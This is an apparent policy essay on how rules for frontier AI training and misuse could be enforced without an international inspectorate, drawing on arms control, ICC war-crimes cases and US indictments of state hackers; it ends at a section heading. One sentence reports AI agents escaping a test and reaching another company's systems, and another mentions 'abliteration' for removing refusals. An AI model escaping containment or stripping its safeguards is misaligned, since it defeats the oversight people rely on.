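# Enforcing rules on frontier AI training and misuse without a compliance body

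## The rules on frontier AI and the problem of enforcing them

Frontier AI refers to the most capable current artificial intelligence models. A small number of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Governments have begun to set rules for how companies train these models and what people may do with them, but no international organisation has the power to check whether anyone keeps the rules. Instead, prosecutors can threaten individuals who break a rule, and states can sign treaties under which they check one another. Both methods have a long record in other fields, from war crimes and state hacking to nuclear missiles and landmines. How far that record applies to AI depends on what there is to check, which in turn depends on how companies make frontier models.

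### What training takes and what it yields

A model consists mainly of weights, a long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the computation that sets these weights. The computer predicts a piece of data, such as the next word of a text, compares the prediction with the actual data, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this step across trillions of words. Engineers measure this computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A FLOP threshold is an amount of training computation, set by law, above which special rules apply to a model. Those rules may forbid the training or attach duties to it.

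Companies publish little about their newest training runs, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives unusually full figures for an older model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. That model is small by the standards of late 2026, but training still requires chips, electricity and people. Meta used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 AI chips and about 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Each chip sustained roughly 400 trillion operations a second, or about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ a second for all of them together. At that rate, the run would take about 67 days without interruption. Each chip can draw 700 watts, so the chips alone needed up to 11.5 megawatts, about the average demand of 9,500 American homes. Cooling and the rest of the data centre added to that. The paper credits several hundred people.

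The trained model is tiny by comparison. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. They fit on one hard disk and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in under two hours. A compressed version runs on a single server with eight H100s, while training took two thousand times as many chips. Once weights leave a company's control, nobody can recall them, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out.

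### Limits on training and bans on misuse

Rules on AI come in two kinds because making a model is much harder than copying or running one. A limit on training applies to whoever runs the data centre. It might cap the FLOP in a training run, or require a company to test a model before the run continues. Training is large-scale and slow, and few organisations can do it. A ban on misuse applies to anyone with access to a finished model. It forbids deliberately using the model to do serious harm, such as attacking a hospital's computers or helping to make a biological weapon. One person with a laptop might break such a ban in an afternoon, and satellite images would not reveal it.

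Companies can prevent some misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by closing accounts. They lose that control when someone else holds the weights. The French-led *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (November 2026), published by the Dutch government on Government.nl, acknowledges the risk of "abliteration", a technique for editing weights so that a model stops refusing. Once a user has done this, only the law can deter them from misusing the model.

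Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved no deliberate misuse. In July, agents built by OpenAI (AI programs that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) escaped a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, speaking to VOA, distinguished unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. Rules against accidents during research belong with the limits on training and testing, because the developer is the one who can prevent those accidents.

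### What binds whom in December 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington on 25 September by establishing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". They also agreed on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Nobody checks either side, and neither faces a penalty for staying silent. The American government wants it that way. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

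Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a channel between the two governments to work, each would first need rules obliging its own companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

The next exchange was due by November. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to trade best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. The main result was an oral understanding. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump,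 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks includes the understanding, as VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

China's account is vaguer than Bessent's. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site volny.centrum.cz, reports that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, and that Xi and Joe Biden had already agreed in 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands.

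Trump announced broader "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on their content, timing or how they would apply. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding. It is unclear whether officials held the working exchange on testing that Bessent had expected. The Straits Times, in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, said the summit promised more cooperation on AI but produced no major breakthrough.

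In the United States, the companies have made promises to their own government. On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Some commentators call it by its formal title, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Yeni Şafak, *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). Each company promised to monitor what its models can do during training and use, set up an internal team to test this monitoring, engage an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of all this work.

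The auditor is the accord's weak point. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, so each company can engage its own auditor. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the accord as voluntary. A company that broke it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty under the accord itself. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the document as a step towards self-regulation, which is a fair description.

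The US government also has unpublished expectations of the companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported on them in August, after a White House meeting with the leading developers. This secrecy makes enforcement harder, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken a rule they have never read.

The Paris declaration has a wider membership and softer terms. Nine governments, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, signed it on 9 November with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The developers promised to build ways to shut a model down, even during training and internal use. All the signatories promised to share information on serious incidents, and the governments promised protected channels for whistleblowers. National authorities and independent evaluators are responsible for checking, so in practice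 each country decides how much of it happens. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign.

The declaration is non-binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa quoted by Global News, had no objection to its contents but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up. He seems right about any signatory that finds its promises burdensome to keep. The declaration may still help by giving companies a common format for reporting incidents, which any later, stricter system would need.

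Some governments want an international body to check compliance. In September, 22 leaders signed A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister had launched. It urges UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Singapore's foreign minister then proposed a UN convention, with verification modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. These are still proposals. According to Biometric Update, neither the United States nor China signed the call.

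The European Union is the exception, because its AI Act is binding and a regulator enforces it. Under the Act, the European Commission presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The company developing the model must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

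The Act's FLOP threshold triggers duties but does not limit how large a model a company may train. The Act covers models that companies place on the European market and excludes AI systems that serve only military or national security purposes, so it would not apply to a government that secretly trained a model for its own army. California has a narrower binding law, which sets transparency duties for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation.

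Governments can also act quickly against companies in their own territory. In June an American directive required Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Governments have no such power over one another. None of the agreements between states described above limits the size of a training run or gives one state a right to inspect another's data centres.

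### What a compliance body can do

A compliance body is a standing organisation that checks whether the parties to a rule follow it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual example. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material to the agency. Its inspectors visit the declared sites, measure the material, seal containers, run cameras and take samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work. In states that have accepted an additional protocol, they can also seek access to other places at short notice. If the evidence shows a violation, the agency's Board of Governors can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council.

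The agency has few powers beyond these. It can withdraw its own technical help, but it cannot arrest an official or impose sanctions. The inspectors who check compliance with the chemical weapons ban also depend on governments to act on what they find.

Enforcement can be divided into three steps. Detection means noticing a violation. Attribution means showing who committed it, to a standard that others accept. Response is the consequence for the violator, such as arrest, sanctions or a rival's decision to abandon the rule as well. A compliance body mostly helps with detection, but it also strengthens attribution because governments that distrust one another may still accept its findings. Without such a body, each government must gather its own evidence and persuade the others that the evidence is genuine.

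The two kinds of AI rule are hard to enforce at different points in this chain. A data centre is on some state's territory, so anyone who detects a forbidden training run there has a good idea whom to hold responsible. A cyberattack becomes apparent when systems fail, but the attacker can be hard to identify because they may have worked through hijacked computers in several countries.

### When the threat of punishment deters

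A simple model, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968, shows how the links combine. Let G be the gain that a violator expects and S the penalty, in the same units. Let p be the probability that the penalty actually falls. The threat deters the violation when

p × S > G

and p is the product of three chances: that someone detects the violation, that someone then attributes it, and that punishment follows.

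Suppose that victims notice half of all violations, that investigators identify the culprit in half of those, and that prosecutors manage to punish one identified culprit in fifty. Then

p = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.005

or one in 200. The penalty must exceed 200 times the gain, so a criminal who expects to make $1 million must fear losing more than $200 million. Perfect detection would double p and bring the multiple down only to 100. If prosecutors instead punished one identified culprit in five, the multiple would fall to 20. Better detectives are worth having, but in a case like this one the obstacle is getting hold of the culprit.

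The same calculation applies to a fine. If a company thought it had a 50% chance of paying the European Union's maximum fine, the fine would deter only breaches worth less than 1.5% of its annual turnover. That may not be enough to deter a company that believes it is in a race for the most valuable technology in the world. An order to withdraw the model from the market would be a stronger deterrent, because it would reduce what the company gains from the breach.

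The model fits a thief or a company much better than it fits a state or an armed group (an organised force that fights in a conflict but is not part of a state). One reason is that states shelter their agents. A government that orders a cyberattack also controls the police who would have to arrest the hackers, so it largely controls the third of the three chances. If it sets that chance at zero, p is zero, and a longer sentence cannot make up for it. Armed groups can do the same for as long as they hold territory. Another reason is that the gain and the penalty fall on different parties, since the state keeps what the hacker stole while the hacker can no longer travel.

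The other reason is survival. A rebel commander who expects to die if he loses has little reason to fear prison, and a government that expects defeat if a rival gets ahead in AI may judge G to be greater than any penalty another state could impose. Suspicion makes this worse, because the more a government believes its rival is cheating, the more it expects to lose by keeping the rule.

Social deterrence, the fear of losing legitimacy, support or standing, can still restrain such actors. It differs from prosecutorial deterrence, which is the fear of arrest, trial and punishment. A group that relies on villagers for food and on foreign sponsors for money can lose both without any arrests, even if it shelters its fighters. In the formula, this loss is another part of S, but one that is much more likely to occur. The size of the loss depends on whether the violator needs anyone's good opinion.

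### Why the time of discovery matters

Punishment is only one way to discourage a violation. The other is to make sure that the violator never collects the gain. For that, discovery has to come early enough for a response to deny the violator its prize, and arms-control specialists call this timely detection. Let q be the chance that discovery and response both come in time. The expected gain shrinks to (1 − q) × G, and the condition becomes

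p × S > (1 − q) × G

With the p of 0.005 from the earlier example and a q of 0.9, the penalty only has to exceed 20 times the gain. If q were close to 1, a small penalty would be enough.

The IAEA's safeguards follow this logic. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a state to make a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within one month, because a state might need only weeks to turn it into a weapon. Governments still have to act on the warning, and even good inspections can be wasted if the Security Council argues for a year.

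Outsiders enforcing a limit on AI training have from the first visible preparations until the end of the training run to stop a violation. For Llama 3.1, that would have been 67 days plus the time it took to install the chips. Once the run ends, the developer can copy the weights in hours, and seizing the data centre no longer undoes the violation. Whether outsiders could find a run in that time depends on how much power and how many chips it needs.

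Misuse leaves much less time to respond. An attacker may have finished before the victim notices anything, which puts q near zero, so enforcement has to rely entirely on p × S. Prosecution therefore seems better suited to misuse and mutual checking to training limits, although each has serious problems even in the area that suits it better.

### What inspection gives away

"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because mutual checking involves a transparency-security trade-off. An agreement needs enough monitoring to convince each side that the other is not cheating, but the same monitoring may expose secrets that a rival could exploit in a war. A deal is possible only if some level of access is high enough to reassure both sides and low enough to be safe. Often no such level exists, so both sides arm even though both would prefer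 a deal, which would leave them in much the same relative position but richer.

They found the trade-off in three settings: Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, competition between the great powers between the two world wars, and the Cold War. By their estimate, these account for almost 40% of all arming by states over two centuries. Three cases cannot prove a general law, but these are large and unlike one another, and the explanation does not require either side to be irrational or to want war.

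AI training looks hard to inspect without exposing secrets. To be sure what a data centre was computing, an inspector would ask for the code, the logs and perhaps the weights. The code contains the methods that give a company or a country its lead, and a hostile inspector who copied the weights would have the product itself. Even a list of sites and power lines would help someone plan an attack. The problem is milder for domestic regulators, because a company can usually sue a regulator that leaks its secrets.

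Both governments are adding to the secrecy. In November the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protect sensitive AI technology and its supply chains, according to The National. That month the US Commerce Department also restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Global Times reported objections from two Chinese ministries. The trade-off affects even the modest incident channel of September, because a useful report of an AI accident would have to describe some of what the model could do. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

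## War-crimes prosecutions against armed groups and governments

Prosecution largely avoids the trade-off between transparency and security. Investigators can build a case after the crime from victims, witnesses and captured documents, so no government has to open its secret sites to a rival in advance. But they need the accused in custody. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague has prosecuted individuals for atrocities since 2002. Its record is the broadest evidence on whether the threat of an international trial restrains people who command soldiers.

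### Whom the court can reach

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, and gives no immunity for high office. In most cases the court can try citizens of a member state wherever they acted, and citizens of any state for crimes on a member's territory. A non-member can accept the court's jurisdiction, as Ukraine did before it joined. The UN Security Council can also refer a non-member to the court, as it did with Sudan and Libya. National courts have priority, and the ICC takes a case only if the state concerned is unwilling or unable to pursue it genuinely.

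The International Criminal Court (ICC) has no police. Member states must arrest suspects on their soil, but non-members usually have no such duty. The court does not try people in their absence. Antonio Cassese, who presided over the earlier tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, called it a "giant without arms and legs". Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, applied the phrase to the ICC in June 2026.

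ICC judges had issued 68 arrest warrants by October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *What is the International Criminal Court?* The court's president told the UN in November 2025 that 33 publicly known warrants were still outstanding, according to News' *International Criminal Court president urges global cooperation to enforce arrest warrants* (2025). The University of Minnesota's *International Criminal Court* reports that 32 suspects were at large in early 2026.

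The number of arrests is less certain. Firstpost's *ICC and its arrest warrants* counted 21 in late 2024, when the court had issued 59 warrants and 30 suspects were at large. Most of the rest had died. At least two more people reached The Hague in 2025: Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, and a Libyan prison official. That makes at least 23 arrests for 68 warrants, so roughly one in three people the court charges ends up in custody. The court keeps some warrants secret, so any public count is approximate.

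Convictions are much rarer. The University of Minnesota counts 13 convictions and four acquittals. Seven of the convictions were for atrocities and the other six were for witness tampering, so the court has convicted about one person of atrocities for every ten warrants.

The average also obscures a large difference between rebel leaders and national leaders. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the court issued warrants for six rebel leaders, five of whom appeared before it, according to openDemocracy's *Beyond deterrence*. No national leader has appeared before the court under a warrant issued while he was in power. The judges have issued such warrants for Omar al-Bashir of Sudan, Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, Vladimir Putin and Benjamin Netanyahu.

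These odds apply only to people the court has already charged, and it charges very few. If it issued warrants for one in 20 of the commanders who ordered atrocities, a commander's chance of custody would be about one in 60. Prison would then have to outweigh the gain 60 times over to meet the deterrence condition set out earlier.

### What a commander and a president have to fear

A rebel commander's own government usually wants him caught and already has soldiers hunting him. A warrant adds foreign police to the search and closes off countries where he might have retired, but that matters little to him if he already expects to die in defeat. A president controls his own police, so he risks trial only if he visits a country willing to arrest him or if he loses power. The risk of trial after losing power gives him another reason to hold on to it.

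Social deterrence works differently on a president than on the commander of an armed group. Foreign donors can cut a president's aid, and human rights groups can turn his voters and judges against him. A commander who wants his own state will need other governments to recognise it, and a reputation for massacres makes that harder. One who lives off smuggled minerals has much less to lose. In either case, the commander's restraint will protect people only if he controls his fighters.

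Some commanders have clearly thought about the court. According to Dancy's (2024) research review, *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention*, the Afghan warlord Abdul Rashid Dostum called 90 of his commanders together in 2002 to warn them that the court might prosecute them. Two Colombian rebel groups wrote internal assessments of their chances of prosecution. Commanders can worry about prosecution without changing what they do, so the harder task is to find out whether fewer civilians died.

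### Killings of civilians under the court's jurisdiction

Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, made the first systematic attempt to measure the court's deterrent effect. They studied 264 rebel groups and 101 states that had had at least one civil war since 1945, using data from 1989 to 2011. For each year, they used the number of civilians intentionally killed by government forces or rebels, from a dataset that draws on media reports and excludes accidental deaths in battle. Governments killed an average of 34 civilians a year, excluding the 1994 Rwandan genocide, and rebel groups killed an average of 83.

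During the period, 52 of the states ratified the Rome Statute and 49 did not. Jo and Simmons compared killings with and without ratification, between countries and within the same country over time. They controlled for other likely influences, including the type of regime, the rule of law, whether a civil war was under way and how many civilians the other side was killing. They also tested the influence of each country's own laws against international crimes, based on their strength, and of the prosecutor's activity, measured as the average number of examinations, investigations and warrants over the previous three years.

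The table shows the expected number of deaths in a case that would otherwise have had 100. The original figures are theirs, and the corrected ones follow from the coefficients they published in 2017.

| Change | Killings by governments | Killings by rebels, as first published | Killings by rebels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state ratifies the Rome Statute | 53 | no clear effect | 171 |
| The prosecutor takes one more action a year | 57 | 83 | 89 |
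| Domestic law becomes one step stronger | 61 | no clear effect | no clear effect |

The estimated effect of ratification on governments is large but imprecise. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 32 to 89 deaths, so the true reduction might be as large as two-thirds or as small as just over a tenth. The figure for the prosecutor's activity calls for more caution because the count covers the whole world. It has the same value for every country in a given year, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that changed in those years. Jo and Simmons tried to separate them by also controlling for whether the court existed yet.

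They found signs of social deterrence among governments too. In states that had ratified, each additional human rights organisation was associated with three to six fewer killings a year, while in other states the number of organisations made almost no difference. Governments that had ratified also killed fewer civilians the more aid they received, and ratification had a much weaker effect on those that received none. The threat of a trial therefore seems to have worked best on governments under pressure from donors or human rights organisations.

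Michael Broache of the University of Tampa then found that a coding error had created duplicate entries in the rebel data. Jo and Simmons removed them, leaving 1,396 of the original 2,196 observations, and published a correction under the same title (Jo and Simmons 2017). The government results did not change. The prosecutor's actions were still associated with fewer rebel killings, but the effect was smaller and only marginally significant, so chance could more easily have produced it. Ratification was now associated with more rebel killings, the opposite of what prosecutorial deterrence predicts. The correction does not explain this result.

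### Rebels who want recognition

Jo and Simmons expected groups that seek independence or autonomy to be the most sensitive to social pressure, because they need foreign support. The original coefficient implies that these groups killed 47% fewer civilians than others. The corrected coefficient implies 24% fewer and is again only marginally significant.

It is doubtful that the court added to this restraint. Jo and Simmons looked for a further decline after 2002 among separatists with disciplined forces. The estimate was in the expected direction but not statistically significant in either version. In the correction, the most consistent predictors of how many civilians rebels kill are the group's military strength relative to the government and the government's own killing.

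The Yugoslav tribunal offers some evidence that prosecutions can restrain armed forces during a war. *Deterring Wartime Atrocities* (McAllister, 2019) argues that a wartime tribunal is most likely to do so when it has secured support for its prosecutions and the armed force is both centralised and dependent on constituencies with liberal values. Many of the armed groups that do the most harm don't meet all these conditions. A militia with no liberal supporters has no one whose disapproval would hurt it, and a loose alliance of gangs cannot carry out an order to stop.

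### States that join because they have little to fear

Governments choose whether to join the court, which makes the finding about them hard to interpret. A critique on OpenGlobalRights, a site for debate on human rights, pointed out that a regime that expects to need massacres to survive has good reason to stay out, while one with no such plans loses nothing by joining. Killings would then be lower among members even if the court deterred nobody. Most of the states that committed large-scale atrocities in the period, such as Libya, Sri Lanka, Sudan and Syria, had not joined. The Security Council referred Libya and Sudan to the court and the killing continued, but these failures did not count against the main result because neither state had ratified the court's treaty.

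A government fighting rebels has another reason to join. It can invite the court to prosecute its enemies and expect prosecutors, who need its help, to be slower to charge its own officers. The critique noted that at the time the court had issued warrants only against rebels in Congo, Uganda and the Central African Republic. Killings had also already begun to fall in many of the ratifying states in the year or so before ratification.

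Jo and Simmons anticipated much of this. They used matching to compare ratifying states with non-ratifying ones that resembled them in ways likely to affect both ratification and killing, and found similar results. The effect also held when they compared each country only with itself over time, and when they allowed for its past use of amnesties, trials and truth commissions. Simmons had given another answer in earlier work. Some states with weak institutions and a history of civil war had joined because they wanted to commit themselves to less violence, and their past suggested that they might otherwise return to violence.

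Matching can only account for what researchers can observe. No dataset records whether a ruler privately expects to need a massacre next year, and Jo and Simmons acknowledged that the method does not fully remove the problem. The critique replied to the argument about commitment that the court may have helped such states avoid backsliding, but that it is a stretch to call this deterrence. The distinction hardly matters to the civilians who survived, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to restrain a government that has not decided to change. Jo and Simmons's results provide little evidence about such a government.

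The same difficulty applies to any treaty that states are free to refuse. Good compliance among members may only show that they did not want to break the rule. A government planning a forbidden AI training run would have as much reason to stay out of an AI treaty as a government planning a massacre would have to stay out of a war-crimes treaty.

### Why a study of African wars found the reverse

McAllister later examined the ICC's record in African civil wars and reached almost the opposite conclusion about governments. As Dancy summarises the study, the court may have deterred atrocities by rebels but not those by state forces. McAllister argues that this is because the court can pursue rebel leaders more easily. Rebels tended to kill fewer civilians when the court did more to pursue suspects during a war. She found no sign that the court's actions made either side more violent.

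The studies disagree largely because they compared different situations. About 70% of the country-years in Jo and Simmons's data had no civil war, so their main result depends partly on how governments behaved in peacetime or during low-level unrest. McAllister looked only at African governments that were fighting for control of their territory. A treaty might be associated with restraint in peacetime or low-level unrest but have no effect during a fight for territory, when the government stands to lose much more.

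They also measured the threat differently. Ratification formally puts a government under the court's jurisdiction, but most of the court's actions in the African wars were against rebels. A president who had invited the prosecutor in and watched her charge his enemies had little reason to feel threatened. McAllister's result is the more useful guide to how a government at war behaves when it has to choose between winning and obeying the rule. But it covers only one continent, and a court that charged more officials might have had more effect on them.

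### When the threat of trial prolongs a war

A leader who fears arrest has a reason to keep fighting. Alyssa Prorok studied civil wars in 48 countries during the International Criminal Court's first eleven years and found no evidence that the court's involvement helped to end them. Under some conditions, the wars lasted longer. In *International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars*, published by Just Security, she explains that a wanted leader avoids peace talks because he might be arrested there, and that the government can no longer offer him a reliable amnesty because the court will not treat it as binding.

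This effect appears only where leaders do not expect punishment at home. A commander whose own side is about to kill him may even prefer prison in The Hague. Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese rebel leader, went to the American embassy in Rwanda in 2013 and asked to be sent to the court, apparently because infighting in his movement, M23, had endangered his life. Ali Kushayb, a militia leader in Darfur, surrendered in 2020 after his protector Bashir had lost power.

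Prorok still thinks the court reduces atrocities overall, so its involvement may save civilians in a given month while prolonging the war. Kim (2026), in *Double Bound*, similarly found that in civil wars between 1946 and 2023, rebels facing a high risk of prosecution both at home and abroad tended to fight longer but treat civilians with more restraint. The mix of domestic and international pressure can shorten wars or limit atrocities but rarely does both.

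The wider evidence in Dancy's review is just as mixed. In Libya in 2011, conduct improved immediately after the court issued statements and warrants. In Kenya, joining the court made little difference to state violence, but killings fell once the prosecutor opened an investigation. The critique on OpenGlobalRights disputed what caused the fall. Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, former enemies, had joined forces against the court and won the 2013 election, and their alliance may explain why killings fell. The case against Kenyatta collapsed after witnesses were bribed and murdered.

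Researchers disagree even about the effects of the court's first conviction, that of the Congolese rebel Thomas Lubanga in 2012. Jo and Simmons cited it as a success because M23 afterwards promised to respect the laws of war and seemed to discipline its troops. A later study by Broache, included in Dancy's review, linked the conviction to more atrocities and more recruitment of children, but found less violence after Ntaganda's surrender the following year. In Dancy's own statistics, more and longer international sentences are associated with fewer atrocities over time. He attributes most of this to punishment expressing a norm, and only a small part to fear.

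### Kony, Putin and Duterte

Uganda's government asked the court to act against the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group notorious for killing villagers and abducting children. The judges issued a warrant for its leader, Joseph Kony, in July 2005. In a separate month-by-month analysis, described on OpenGlobalRights, Jo, Simmons and Mitch Radtke found that LRA violence rose after Uganda joined the court and fell after the investigation began in February 2004. They ruled out the group's move to another country and a lack of fighting as explanations. Their critics attributed the fall to military defeats and the loss of a refuge in Sudan, and noted that the killing resumed once the LRA had regrouped in Congo. The LRA's history alone cannot show which explanation is right, because the investigation and the setbacks came at around the same time.

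The peace talks are clearer evidence that prosecution can have a downside. Uganda's president offered the LRA an amnesty in May 2006, and the court's spokesperson replied that Uganda was obliged to help with the arrests. According to Just Security, Kony did not attend the signing of the peace agreement in Juba in April 2008 because he feared arrest. Interaksyon's *Netayahu, Putin and Bashir among ICC war crimes suspects at large* (2025) listed him as still at large in March 2025, nearly 20 years after the warrant. The court did convict one of his brigade commanders, Dominic Ongwen, of 61 crimes and sentenced him to 25 years, according to the ICC's *The Court Today* (2024).

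The case against Vladimir Putin tests whether the International Criminal Court can act against the leader of a nuclear power. In March 2023 its judges issued a warrant for him over the unlawful deportation of children from occupied parts of Ukraine. Russia is not a member, but the court claims jurisdiction because the alleged crimes began on Ukrainian territory. In October 2025 Putin paid a state visit to Tajikistan, which did not arrest him despite its duty as a member to do so. The court criticised Tajikistan for the failure in March 2026. As long as Putin stays in power and avoids countries that might arrest him, his chance of arrest is close to zero.

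Duterte was also a president who defied the court. The Philippines left the ICC in 2019, during his term, but the court kept its jurisdiction over crimes from the years of membership. The authorities arrested him in Manila in March 2025, nearly three years after he left office and after his family had fallen out with his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr. In April 2026, the judges confirmed charges of crimes against humanity over killings in his anti-drug campaign, according to Khaleej Times' *What is the ICC, why does it go after Netanyahu, Duterte, Putin* (2026). They set his trial to start on 30 November. He denies the accusations.

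The International Criminal Court had similar legal powers over Putin and Duterte, but Duterte had left office and no longer controlled the police. His arrest came too late to protect the people who died in his campaign. It may worry other leaders who expect to retire and see their rivals take power. Leaders who expect to rule until they die have less reason to worry, and the risk of arrest gives others a new reason not to step down. Leaders who lose power can still avoid trial at the court. Sudan jailed Omar al-Bashir after the 2019 uprising but never sent him to The Hague.

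### Retaliation against the court

Several governments have retaliated against the court over its cases. In December 2025 a Moscow court sentenced nine ICC officials in their absence to up to 15 years in prison, and Russia has since asked the Netherlands to extradite them, according to UA.News' *Russia is demanding that the Netherlands extradite the ICC officials*. The United States, which is not a member either, had supported the court's investigations in Darfur and Uganda, but turned against the court over the Israeli warrants and an investigation into American personnel in Afghanistan. By October 2026 it had imposed sanctions on 13 court officials, including nine judges.

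In July 2026 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced a campaign to dismantle what he called the International Criminal Court's threat to American sovereignty. He said he would press members to leave and penalise organisations that work with the court (Quell, 2026, *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*). Chad cited a call from an American official when it withdrew. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger had announced their departure in 2025, accusing the court of neocolonial repression. Venezuela followed in July 2026, while the court was investigating alleged crimes under the country's former president, Nicolás Maduro.

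Tajikistan gave notice on 20 November that it would leave the International Criminal Court (ICC), eight months after the court had faulted it over Putin's visit. Tajikistan and the Pacific island state of Naoero, formerly Nauru, bring the number of countries that have left or are leaving to seven out of roughly 125, according to Israel National News' *Trump's campaign against ICC gains Momentum as Tajikistan moves to leave*.

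Dancy asks why powerful people would campaign against a court they did not fear. Retaliation on this scale does suggest that warrants have some effect on suspects, if only by embarrassing them and restricting their travel. But the governments concerned have found it easier to weaken the court than to give up the conduct it prosecutes, and each member that leaves gives suspects another country they can visit safely.

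Leaving the court offers less protection than it seems to, because a withdrawal takes effect only after a year and does not cancel earlier obligations, as Duterte's case shows. The greater danger may be to social deterrence. In Jo and Simmons's data, which end in 2011, joining the court had a stronger effect where governments depended more on aid. Rubio has now said that the United States may cut aid to allies that support the court, so a poor government could lose money by arresting a suspect.

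## American criminal charges against state hackers

No international court has tried anyone for hacking on a government's behalf, so the United States has turned to its own courts. Since 2014, American prosecutors have charged soldiers, intelligence officers and contractors from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Most of the accused live where only their own government could arrest them. Prosecutors knew this from the start and had aims besides imprisonment.

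### The charges of May 2014

On 19 May 2014 the Justice Department announced that a grand jury in Pennsylvania had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking and economic espionage. The six victims were in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries, and included Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and Alcoa. The department's announcement, *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, called these the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking.

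The officers belonged to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Security researchers had publicly traced years of corporate theft to the unit in February 2013, and the Pentagon accused the Chinese military that May, but China denied the accusations. Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying then weakened Washington's position, according to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye.

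The leaks made it important for the United States to say exactly what China was doing wrong. The United States also breaks into foreign computers, so it could hardly object to all spying. It objected instead to governments stealing trade secrets to help their own companies. When hackers who were probably Chinese spies took the personnel records of 21.5 million people from a federal agency, American officials treated the theft as ordinary espionage and prosecutors did not charge anyone.

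John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security division, described the indictment as one of the legal tools for protecting the country (U.S. Department of Justice, *Assistant Attorney General for National Security John Carlin Speaks*). Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, wrote on Lawfare the next day that the United States had only complained until then. He argued that naming officers was bound to offend China, so it suggested that the United States might retaliate further even if doing so harmed its own interests. He thought this could work only if the United States kept up its resolve. China responded by summoning the American ambassador and suspending cooperation on cyber issues (Tandon, 2014, *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*).

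### What a charge does besides threatening prison

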